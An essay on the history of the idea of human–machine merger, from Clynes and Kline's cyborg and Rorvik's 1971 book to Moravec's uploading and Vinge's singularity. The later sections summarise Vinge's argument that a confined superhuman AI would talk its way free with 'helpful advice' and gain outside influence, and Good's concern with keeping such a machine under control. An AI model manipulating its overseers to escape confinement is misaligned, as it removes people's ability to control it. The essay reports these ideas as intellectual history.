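# David Rorvik's As Man Becomes Machine and the idea of merging with machines, 1971 to 2026

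## The cyborg idea and Rorvik's book of 1971

David Rorvik (born 1944) is an American science journalist who covered medicine for *Time* magazine. In 1971 he published *As Man Becomes Machine: The Evolution of the Cyborg*, a popular book about joining humans to machines. He is better known for a 1978 book about a cloned man, which most people regard as a hoax.

A cyborg is an organism with built-in artificial parts that regulate or extend its functions. The word was eleven years old when Rorvik's book came out, but the idea was much older. It later became part of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, and of speculation about a technological singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than human makes the future unpredictable to people. Today people disagree about whether merging with artificial intelligence could protect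 them from it. Rorvik wrote about some of this early, but resemblance alone can't show whether anyone later got it from him. It also can't show what he took from earlier work, because by 1971 he had plenty to draw on.

### A word for astronauts

Manfred Clynes, an engineer and physiologist, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined "cyborg" while thinking about space travel. The usual way to keep a crew alive in space is to send a sealed bubble of Earth's atmosphere with them. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) compared this to a fish taking a little water ashore, and noted that the bubble could burst. Clynes and Kline proposed adapting the traveller instead, using drugs, surgery and electronics, without changing heredity.

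The body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry within limits without conscious effort, which physiologists call homeostasis. A cyborg, as Clynes and Kline defined it, takes in outside components that extend this self-regulation to a new environment. The components must work as unconsciously as the organs do. An astronaut who had to keep checking instruments and making adjustments to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine". Automatic devices would handle these tasks and leave the person free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

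Their worked example is blood pressure. A sensor measures the astronaut's pressure, and a controller compares the reading with a reference value chosen for conditions in space. The difference determines how much of a drug an implanted pump releases. The drug changes the pressure, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats without the astronaut noticing. S. Rose had already developed such a pump, a capsule driven by osmotic pressure that could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Researchers had implanted it in rabbits and rats and used it to give people the drug heparin. The article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one of these capsules under its skin.

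The capsule on its own had no feedback. Clynes and Kline said sensing and controlling mechanisms could be combined with it, but mentioned none in the rat. Their one illustrated case therefore did not meet their own definition of a cyborg, because it had the part that acts but lacked the parts that sense and compare. They thought a complete loop was possible with existing technology, given suitable drugs, but conceded that someone would first have to find out what blood pressure was best in space.

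Their other suggestions range from the nearly practical to the speculative. A radiation sensor would trigger injections of protective drugs. Cooling the body would slow its metabolism, reducing the ten pounds of oxygen, fluid and food that an astronaut uses each day. It would also help keep the blood from boiling at very low pressure, which might let an astronaut leave the ship without a pressure suit. A fuel cell running in reverse would break down carbon dioxide and recirculate the oxygen, making breathing unnecessary.

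One proposal is hard to reconcile with the promise of freedom. Clynes and Kline expected that someone on a long voyage might become psychotic, and they admitted that no automatic system could fully deal with it. Because people in that state often deny that anything is wrong and may refuse medication, Clynes and Kline proposed that a companion or a controller on Earth should be able to trigger the implanted pump remotely. The founding paper therefore already describes a built-in device taking control away from its wearer, although that control passes to other people and not to a machine.

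The astronaut in the paper does the thinking, and the paper does not discuss machines that reason or minds connected to computers.

### What others had already written

The oldest and most radical version came from the British physicist J. D. Bernal. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he argued that selective breeding and changes to heredity would always be slow and limited by flesh and blood, and that building foreign parts into the living body would be quicker. In what he called "a fable", an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between abandoning his body and abandoning his life. Because the brain matters most, surgeons keep it alive on a supply of fresh blood, which Bernal noted experimenters had already managed with a dog. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so the surgeons also attach its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives electrical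 signals.

Bernal went on to work out a regular course of life, in which people would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in ordinary bodies, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergo an unpleasant conversion. The resulting "mechanical man" would be a brain in a short rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion, and whatever eyes, instruments and limbs the task required. Some limbs could be far away from the cylinder. Such a person might live three hundred years, perhaps a thousand.

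Bernal also imagined connecting brains with one another. He reasoned that if a nerve could send signals to an electrical device, it could also send them to another person's brain, by wire or radio. Minds in permanent contact would begin to act as one organism, whose shared memories would continue as older members died and new ones replaced them. He thought synthetic parts could replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness. All the minds that merge in this scheme are human. The machines carry signals and follow the brain's directions, and Bernal was not proposing a defence against a rival intelligence.

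He also raised an objection that still holds up: there is no reason to cut people open if responsive machines outside an unaltered body could provide all the extra control anyone needs. Bernal granted that the first converted people might perform worse than healthy ones. But he argued that the body's own limits must eventually hold people back, and that the mechanised would then overtake them. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote. His reply depends on how soon people would reach those limits, and he gave no date.

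In the late 1960s the psychiatrist Warren Brodey and the writer Nilo Lindgren in effect took the other side of that argument. In *Human Enhancement Through Evolutionary Technology* they described human enhancement as a way of involving people in technology as it evolves, through a continuing "dialogue" between the two. The machines would surround the person and adapt to them, without surgery. Their use of the phrase was looser than the usual one today, which is using technology to raise human abilities above the normal range rather than to restore lost ones.

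In their second article, *Human Enhancement*, Brodey and Lindgren called artificial intelligence the crucial ingredient of this plan and looked forward to a day when it would be a common facility, like the mail or the telephone. They urged designers to take seriously a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. They had some working examples. L. J. Fogel and two colleagues had written a program that started with an arbitrary rule for predicting a sequence of symbols, altered the rule at random, kept whichever version predicted better, and repeated the cycle. It got through many generations in minutes, and its results could surprise the programmer. Douglas Engelbart had spent nearly ten years working on using computers to augment "human intellect".

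So articles for engineers had discussed self-improving machines alongside the enhancement of people before Rorvik's book came out. Brodey and Lindgren wanted self-improving machines to serve human enhancement. In discussing Minsky's remark, their second article treats it as a reason for designers to hurry and does not suggest that people would need to be enhanced to keep up.

D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965) was written for the general reader. Kirkus Reviews outlined its contents. Halacy started with an ape-like ancestor picking up a tool, much as Bernal had, and ended with "a man-made man with immortal life". In between, he covered chimpanzee kidneys in human patients, monkey brains that survived for up to eighteen hours outside the body and still responded to sights and sounds, and naval volunteers breathing helium and oxygen at seven times normal pressure. The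 reviewer noted that Halacy passed no judgment on whether people were overreaching.

Halacy did mention the fear of machines. In a passage that the blog Paisaje Futuro (2011) reproduces, he lists "the impending take-over by the computer and other machines" among the wonders and frights of the age, next to space travel. He then turns to the cyborg as "another development" that most people have failed to notice, but he does not present it as a remedy for the take-over.

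The remaining piece was a working connection to the brain. A brain–computer interface is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer, in one direction or both. José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale University, had built a close forerunner that used radio. He lowered a thin shaft of electrodes through a small hole in the skull, fixed it with dental cement, and left a socket on the outside of the head. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado (1969) described instruments he named "stimoceivers", which plugged into this socket and let an animal or a person move about freely. Each could stimulate three points in the brain by radio and send back recordings from three channels. Bernal's wired nerve was no longer purely imaginary, though three channels were far from enough for a shared mind.

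Delgado's work also led people to voice their fears publicly. According to Scientific American, a 1970 New York Times Magazine cover story hailed him as the prophet of a "psychocivilized society" whose members would alter their own mental functions, and reported that some of his Yale colleagues saw "frightening potentials" in the work. The worry is understandable, because a device that lets people alter their own mental functions could also let someone else alter them. Rorvik's book came out the following year.

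### *As Man Becomes Machine*

This section's account of the book's contents relies on thin descriptions of it, not on its text. The entry *Cyborgs* in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has one sentence on the book, crediting Rorvik with popularising the idea and quoting two phrases. The fullest account is a blog post, Freaky Trigger's *As Man Becomes Machine!* (2004), by someone who had just bought a copy in a charity shop and had read only the blurb and a page opened at random. Together they provide a list of topics and a few of Rorvik's own words, but not his arguments.

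Enhancing people is the best documented of the book's four main themes. Its topics included "The Medical Cyborg", a term that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction applies, in its elementary form, to people with artificial limbs or pacemakers. Such devices restore abilities more than they enhance them. Biofeedback goes further, using an instrument to show people a signal from their own body, such as heart rate or brain waves, so that they can learn to influence it. This brings an unconscious function under deliberate control, which is nearly the reverse of what Clynes and Kline wanted, machinery that would regulate the body below the level of awareness. Both count as extending what a person can do, which suggests how broad the meaning of "cyborg" had become by 1971.

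The book also dealt with telefactors, which baffled the blogger. Time's *Technology: Extending Man's Grasp* explains "telefactoring" as doing something at a distance. In a scheme by the electrical engineer William Bradley, an astronaut on the ground would strap himself into a harness that closely duplicated a machine in orbit. The astronaut would supply the judgment and skill, and only the machine would make the trip. Bernal had imagined much the same for his brains in cylinders, but Bradley's astronaut could leave the harness afterward.

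Rorvik's word for the second theme, merging with machines, was "melding". The encyclopedia quotes the word without its sentence, so it could refer to artificial limbs, wired brains or something more complete. In the present debate, "merger" means more narrowly joining human minds to AI so closely that the two act as one system, and no confirmed detail of the book describes that. Brodey and Lindgren had also written of "melding", but they meant blending artificial intelligence with physical equipment. The shared word is weak evidence that Rorvik had read them, because it is an ordinary one.

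On the third theme, going beyond biology, Rorvik wrote of a "new era of participant evolution", in which people deliberately change their own bodies and minds instead of waiting for natural selection. Clynes and Kline had expressed this idea in the first sentence of their article, where they wrote that space travel invites man "to take an active part in his own biological evolution". They also coined "cyborg", the word in Rorvik's subtitle, so a debt to them looks likely on this theme alone, either directly or through an intermediary such as Halacy. The blurb of the charity-shop copy promised something about living forever, and the book discussed "total prosthesis", which suggests replacing the whole body, as Bernal had proposed. The page opened at random mentioned "the imitation brain", which may have meant a computer, a model of nerve tissue or a replacement organ. Neither phrase is explained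 in the Freaky Trigger post.

The fourth theme is the fear of losing control or losing one's humanity, and the evidence for it comes mostly from a subtitle and blurb. The copy described in 2004 was subtitled *The Chilling Investigation of Humanity's Robot Future*, and its blurb mentioned terror and nightmares alongside fascination and dreams. Publishers commission such language to sell books. The 1971 original and the British hardback of *As Man Becomes Machine* (1973) have a calmer subtitle, *The Evolution of the Cyborg*. The only worry traceable to the text itself is the modest one that robots might someday replace factory workers.

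The book's household robot, FREDERICK, is benign. It was a computer that could hold an intelligent conversation, play chess and, according to the blogger, serve as an occasional table. The first letters of its name stood for "Family Robot for Entertainment, Discussion, Education", and the rest for the retrieval of information and the collation of knowledge. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh began building a series of robots named Freddy in 1969, one of which is now held by National Museums Scotland. Donald Michie, who led the team, said in 2002 that the name came from "Friendly Robot for Education, Discussion and Entertainment", with the same ending about information and knowledge. The match is too close for chance, so Rorvik was most likely reporting on Michie's project or on plans connected with it. The blogger found the section over-optimistic in 2004. Computers now converse and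 play chess well, but family robots have taken longer to develop.

The evidence does not establish that Rorvik discussed machines more intelligent than people, or that he offered merger as an answer to them. FREDERICK is a companion and the factory robots compete with people for jobs, and neither role requires a machine cleverer than its owner. Two short descriptions that don't mention the subject are poor evidence that it is absent from a book of some two hundred pages, particularly since Halacy had already written of a takeover by computers and Minsky's remark about self-improving programs was in circulation. Rorvik could easily have come across both. But that is no reason to credit him with writing about superhuman machines, still less with arguing that people should join such machines to be safe from them.

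### The cloned man

Rorvik is best known for a later book, *In His Image: The Cloning of a Man* (1978), which claimed that he had helped a rich businessman, "Max", to produce a child who was Max's clone. Derek Bromhall, a British scientist, sued the publisher, J. B. Lippincott, because the book had used his name and parts of his doctoral thesis without permission. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Rorvik, David*, the judge in pre-trial proceedings called the book "a fraud and a hoax". Lippincott settled in 1982, paid $100,000 and stated publicly that the book was a hoax. Rorvik denied that it was a hoax and refused to join or contribute to the settlement. The judge's finding did not concern *As Man Becomes Machine*, which the same entry calls "a useful study" of cyborg developments at the time. Still, the earlier book's claims about what particular laboratories had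 achieved are best checked against a second source. A US paperback of *As Man Becomes Machine* came out in November 1978, the same year that the cloning story made the front pages.

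## FM-2030 and Hans Moravec on going beyond the body, 1970 to 1999

Rorvik mostly reported on devices that people had built or planned. In the same years, other writers treated such devices as first steps. They thought that if artificial organs could keep patients alive, people could and should go on replacing parts until little of the original body remained.

That "ought", which covered defeating ageing and death as well as replacing organs, separates transhumanism from an interest in cyborgs. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for a vaguer hope that the human species could "transcend itself", a phrase quoted in *Cyborg Mind*. The writers of the 1970s were much more specific about the hardware.

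Robert Ettinger argued for freezing the dead in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). In *Man into Superman* (1972), he described what they might become after waking. Kirkus Reviews listed some of his designs, including a bloodhound's nose, an eagle's eyes and a coat of hair tougher than armour. Winston Duke, reviewing the book in *Reason*, noticed that it emphasized prosthesis and "cyborg-type modifications" more than cloning. Ettinger also thought it possible to store a personality electronically or move it out of the body, and he imagined people as beings of "pure mind" gliding through the cosmos. Duke liked the book but thought this part plainly mistaken because it treated the mind as independent of matter.

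### FM-2030

F. M. Esfandiary (1930–2000), the son of an Iranian diplomat, played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, worked for a United Nations commission on Palestine and published several novels before he took up futurism. In the 1980s he renamed himself FM-2030, after the year he expected to turn 100. *Man of the Future*, Mar's profile of him, quotes his books at length.

FM-2030 divided human evolution into two phases. People are now "animal-human", the product of biological accidents, and will become "post-animal" as they learn to alter their own biology and surroundings. A transhuman is someone working towards the second phase. The term therefore depends more on a person's aims than on any device in their body, and a patient with a pacemaker is not necessarily transhuman. *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) included questionnaires for readers to check whether their way of life was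 futurist enough.

FM-2030 objected to the human body because evolution had imposed it on people, under pressure from a hostile environment. "We did not choose our body," he wrote. He saw nothing sacred in a liver or a kidney, and suggested lasers, radar and sonar for the eyes, antennas for the ears, and perhaps gills and wings. He considered death the worst of these unchosen limits, and in the early 1970s he expected people to defeat it within thirty or forty years. He died of pancreatic cancer at sixty-nine, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation froze his head.

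The argument from choice supports less than he wanted. It may show that people are free to change a body they didn't choose, but it doesn't show that they should. Nobody chooses a first language either, and few people see that as a reason to give it up. The claim that people should change their bodies has to rest on how bad ageing and death are.

In *Up-Wingers* (1973), FM-2030 applied the same reasoning to loneliness, which he blamed on people being "separate biological entities". Electrodes and minicomputers would let them enter and leave one another's consciousness when they liked. This proposal was milder than that of Bernal, who had expected joined minds to become a single lasting organism. But FM-2030 also looked forward to "telehumans", whose brains would always be connected to other brains and to machines, and it is hard to see how they could leave.

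FM-2030 had several answers to the fear of dehumanisation. He thought people who complained of alienation from nature had forgotten that technology had replaced the "mass subjugation and mass murder" on which past civilisations rested. Anyone nostalgic for nature, he said, should go to the jungle and listen to one animal eating another. He also rejected the idea that machines diminish their makers. "When I see a skyscraper I do not feel dwarfed by it," he wrote in *Optimism One* (1970), explaining that he felt extended by it. He believed that nothing people make is artificial, so a body remade by choice would be more human than the one evolution had provided.

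Only this last answer bears on cyborgs, and it is too broad. If whatever people make of themselves counts as human, no change could dehumanise anyone, even one that left them docile or cruel. People who worried about Delgado's implants wanted to know who would control the transmitter, which a broader definition of "human" does not settle. FM-2030's plans raise the same worry. He wanted humanity to decide jointly how many babies to have each week, and to make them from "our healthiest sex cells". Mar notes that he seemed unable to work out how to organise this or judge which cells were healthiest.

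*Optimism One* came out in 1970, a year before *As Man Becomes Machine*, so FM-2030 cannot have taken his outlook from Rorvik. It is less clear how much of his detailed programme he had worked out by then. The skyscraper passage is from *Optimism One*, but the plan to connect brains is from *Up-Wingers*, which came out two years after Rorvik's book.

### Moravec's operation

FM-2030 had little interest in how any of this would work. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a procedure and a timetable in *Mind Children* (1988). He gave a shorter version in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book.

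Moravec based his timetable on the retina, the best understood major part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying about ten results a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise multiplier, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Computing power had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would match the brain in about forty years.

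The compromise has little effect on the predicted date, though it looks arbitrary. Using either of the two original figures would change the answer by a factor of ten, which at Moravec's rate of progress moves the date by less than seven years. The estimate depends more on the assumption that the rest of the brain works enough like the retina for the comparison to hold. In the preface to his next book (1998), Moravec still put humanlike machines forty years away, but he now expected them to run on a $1,000 computer instead of a $10,000 one.

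Moravec did not want to be a spectator in the era of superhuman machines. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he called his proposals a solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken in every area". People would be left out of everything interesting unless they kept up "personally and intimately" with the technologies of thought. Moravec was clearly recommending a change in people as an answer to superhuman machines, and no confirmed detail of Rorvik's book shows Rorvik doing the same. But Moravec wanted to keep people from being excluded, not to protect them from attack.

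Moravec rejected two less drastic remedies. Genetic engineering would still produce brains made of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Moving a living brain into a robot body, as Bernal had proposed and as Rorvik's "total prosthesis" may have meant, would remove most physical limits but would not raise the brain's fixed intelligence. That left mind uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

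In the operation that Moravec describes, the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon numbs and opens the skull, then places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models this layer, then starts it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

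The patient then tests the program by pressing a button, which makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's output where the tissue's signals would have gone. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should notice no difference. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient looks out from a new robot body. A control marked "speed" now lets the patient think a thousand times faster.

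The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found this horrific when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990. He also doubted that the button would reveal much. A patient might well not notice the loss of a small piece of cortex, and as more of the brain was removed, less of the mind would be left to notice anything. Awareness could fade out during the operation without anyone reporting a problem.

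Penrose contrasted Moravec's assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness with two other views. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle simulate a brain's activity without being conscious. Penrose himself suspected that the brain does something no computation can reproduce. The button could help test Penrose's view, because if he is right, the program's signals should differ from the tissue's. It can't show whether Moravec or Searle is right, because a perfect simulation would send the same signals to the patient's mouth, and the patient would report feeling fine in either case.

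### One person, two copies

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Moravec used "body identity" for the view that a person is the stuff of a particular body, which implies that copying the pattern and destroying the original kills someone. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly".

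Moravec argued for the pattern view with a matter transmitter, which scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends a description to a receiver that builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the pattern view, the traveller has arrived. If two receivers pick up the message, two people step out, each with the same memories and an equal claim to be the traveller. Moravec said that both are, much as a sentence printed in thousands of books is still one message. He conceded that a person is also a process, and that the two will diverge as soon as they start living. On his view, destroying one copy at the instant of arrival kills nobody, but destroying it a year later is murder.

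This answer has a logical problem. If both copies are the same person as the traveller, they must be the same person as each other, yet Moravec himself counts two people after a year. Choosing one copy as the traveller would be arbitrary. If neither is the traveller, then the traveller died on a trip that would have been safe with only one receiver. Moravec could avoid the problem by giving up strict identity and saying that what matters is how much of the pattern continues. He sometimes leaned this way, as when he said that a recent backup would save "most of you". This position is coherent, but it amounts to less than people usually mean by survival.

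Moravec allowed for a scan that leaves the original body intact, and joked about disposing of the old body properly. But an hour after such a scan, the person on the table can still think, make plans and dread being disposed of, and the copy's long future does nothing for them. Moravec attributed such reluctance to instincts from our "one-copy past" and compared it to fear of flying. A nervous passenger can look up the accident rate, but no equivalent fact can reassure the person on the table, because whether the copy's survival counts as theirs is the point in dispute. The gradual operation only postpones this problem, because once the mind is a program, anyone can copy it. The philosopher Susan Schneider later raised the identity problem against proposals to merge with AI.

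Clynes and Kline's cyborg astronaut keeps a living body, and the machinery helps that body regulate itself, so there is only ever one astronaut. An upload has no body left to regulate, and it can run in several places, travel by laser and restart from a backup. Moravec saw the cyborg as an unfinished stage, and at the end of the operation he told the reader, "You are no longer a cyborg halfbreed".

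### Mind children

Moravec forecast that machines would succeed humans whether or not people uploaded their minds. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and called them "children of our minds". In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people should give these children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

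Moravec's comparison of machines to children makes displacement sound natural, but it assumes that the machines will share human goals and values, as parents most hope their children will. Moravec expected this, but he also said that the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints, and it is not obvious why such intelligences would keep those goals and values.

In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec suggested funding humanity's retirement by taxing robot companies. The age for social security would be lowered "towards birth", until the pension supported nearly everyone. People would keep the vote and deny it to robots. They would also build laws into the companies' software so that the companies would not be inclined to cheat.

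The same essay suggests that uploading would offer little safety. A human transformed into an extensible robot might be dangerous, so anyone who wanted a major conversion would have to give up their legal status as a human, including the vote and police protection, and leave Earth with a severance payment. In space these "Exes" would compete with former companies, and stronger neighbours would probably consume any that fell behind. Eventually an expanding wave of computation would reach Earth, and the robots guarding the planet would be unable to stop it. People who had stayed on Earth might carry on as simulations in much larger minds.

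The winners would not keep the pattern that was supposed to make them who they were, either. Moravec expected uploaded minds to trade memories and skills until each consisted mostly of other people's experiences. He concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with transcriptions of people. If so, uploading extends a person's time as themselves, but the pattern view gives little reason to call what follows survival.

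### The critics of disembodiment

By the early 1990s Moravec had readers in an organised transhumanist movement. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". The essay appeared the following year in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference on transhumanist thought.

Critics outside the movement thought it had misunderstood what a mind is. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles objected that people had come to treat intelligence as the manipulation of symbols rather than as something living creatures do in a world. She also traced the belief that information can pass "unchanged among different material substrates", dividing its history into periods that Bendle (2002) summarised in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*.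 Homeostasis was the leading idea from 1945 to 1960, which fits Clynes and Kline's cyborg. Virtuality became the leading idea after 1985, the period in which *Mind Children* appeared.

Bendle himself criticized the transhumanist Max More; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge completely with their technology; and the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, who was putting implants in his own body. Much of this criticism applies to Moravec too. Bendle asked what part of human life, such as love, care or creativity, would improve if a brain processed information a million times faster. He also asked whom writers meant when they announced that "we" would soon defeat death. They seemed to him to speak for a small, rich minority, while millions of people were dying of AIDS without affordable treatment.

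The best reply to Hayles is that Moravec largely agreed with her about symbols. He had spent his career on robots because he thought seeing and moving were harder than reasoning, and in *After Life* he complained that reasoning programs had no real knowledge of their subjects. He also expected uploads to need bodies. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he estimated that a mind would fit in 10<sup>15</sup> bits, but that the simulated body and surroundings needed as "life support" to keep it sane might take a thousand times as much. He denied only that the body had to be the original one, or biological.

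He did not hold this position consistently. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) called the senses "increasingly liabilities" and thought it far better to bypass sensory processing once the eyes and visual cortex were artificial. This is very close to the view Hayles attacked. The reply also leaves Bendle's second question unanswered. Moravec's universal pension would share out wealth after the robots arrived, but it depends on voters and tax offices strong enough to collect that wealth, which the people Bendle had in mind often lacked.

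### Whether any of them cited Rorvik

No citation of Rorvik by Ettinger, FM-2030 or Moravec has turned up. Moravec's *After Life* and *Dualism Through Reductionism* do not mention him, although the latter credits a method of mind transfer to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. In the 1998 preface, Moravec traced his ideas to a childhood construction set and to an argument he was having at Stanford in 1978 about how much computing power intelligence needs. Mar does not mention Rorvik in connection with FM-2030, and neither review of Ettinger's book mentions him. This is weak evidence, since reviews and profiles seldom list their subjects' sources, and the books' own notes and bibliographies could still cite him. Ettinger and FM-2030, at least, started without Rorvik, since each had published a book about the human future before 1971.

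## Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on merging with superhuman machines, 1983 to today

Moravec wanted people to become machines so that machines would not leave them behind. He assumed that machines would keep improving after they matched people. The standard argument for this is older than Rorvik's book.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Today such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could,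 and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Today this is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Despite the risk of extermination, Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

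Good's argument shows that a better machine is possible, but not how much better or how soon. The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. If the first redesign added half of the original machine's ability, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total would never reach twice the starting level. Good also defined the machine by comparing it with individuals, whereas large teams design computers. He could have answered that a thousand copies of the machine could work as a team.

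### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first published piece on the singularity. He made the full case ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had reportedly spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress, not superhuman intelligence.

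Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might achieve it alone, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first route leaves people out. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a prediction he based largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware.

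Vinge expected change to be very fast after that. People can test solutions in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them on living creatures. He thought machines that could run such tests much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had argued that people could safely use a superhuman machine's results by confining it or binding it with rules. Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. If a captor took one minute to reply, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to release. This example assumed only a human-level mind running fast. He expected a superhuman mind to differ in kind, and compared the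 gap to the one between dogs and people. A dog's mind would probably not reach human insight even if it ran for a thousand years.

Extra time to think can't supply facts the prisoner has no way of learning, and captors who ignored all advice might keep control. But people would build such a machine for its advice, and each time they acted on that advice, the machine would gain some influence outside.

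Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able, so competition would favour more dangerous models. He also argued that legal bans would only ensure that someone else built the machines first. Both arguments assume that rivals are close behind and cannot check whether the others are holding back. If one developer had a long lead, or if inspections worked, developers could make their machines safer with less risk of being overtaken.

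Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, but thought survival might be more frightening. Superhuman minds might still have uses for minds of about human ability. They could use some only to process signals and make others so devoted to a single task that people today would consider them mentally ill.

### Amplifying people instead

Intelligence amplification means using machines to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial mind. Vinge thought amplification was probably much easier. The hardest problems of development are already solved in people, whereas he assumed that AI researchers would have to work out what people are and then build machines that were "all of that". AI developers have since avoided this requirement by training systems on enormous amounts of data, which produces abilities that nobody fully understands, so amplification may not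 be easier after all.

Many of the projects Vinge proposed were modest, such as portable computers, better tools for working in groups, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. The world champion Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat the best program playing alone. As the programs improved, the human partners had less to add. A person can strengthen a team only by contributing something the machine lacks, and the same would presumably be true of a person wired to a machine.

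Vinge also discussed direct connections to the brain, and thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help some people paralysed by strokes. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require understanding vision in detail and placing a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast channel while leaving the existing senses intact would be "vastly more intractable", and putting a grid of receivers into a fully formed brain would not be enough. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could form around the connection, so if he was right, the closest kind of merger might be available only to people not yet born.

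Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he had not. One early reader pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution had taught people to treat competition as deadly, and thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This seriously challenges the idea that keeping a human at the centre makes a system humane. But a mind built from scratch would not inherit human affection or pity either, and current AI systems have some human habits because they learn largely from human writing.

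Even the best outcome, in which people would become their own successors and might live as long as the universe, troubled Vinge. To avoid repeating itself like a loop of tape, a mind would have to keep growing, and it might then feel little for the person it had once been. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he still counted amplification among the possible paths and said that the singularity could be catastrophic.

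Vinge's 1993 essay lists thirty sources, none of them by Rorvik. Vinge cited Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" (1962) and his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) for the idea of linking brains directly to computers. Both stories came out before *As Man Becomes Machine*, so he did not need to get the idea from Rorvik.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Vinge treated merger as one possibility among several. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, predicted when it would happen. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the brain and that their speed was doubling every twelve months. Twenty doublings multiply speed by about a million, so he expected computers to match the brain's speed and memory by around 2020.

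Several of the book's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A $1,000 personal computer performs about a trillion calculations per second | Roughly right for a computer with a good graphics card, too high for its main processor |
| 2009 | People commonly use translating telephones | Several years early |
| 2009 | Most routine business transactions are between a person and a "virtual personality" | Wrong |
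| 2019 | A $1,000 device about equals the brain's computing ability | Depends on the estimate of the brain |
| 2019 | Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main way to communicate with people and the Web | Wrong: people used phones and other ordinary screens |
| 2019 | People begin to have relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers | Right on a small scale: the companion chatbot Replika came out in 2017 |

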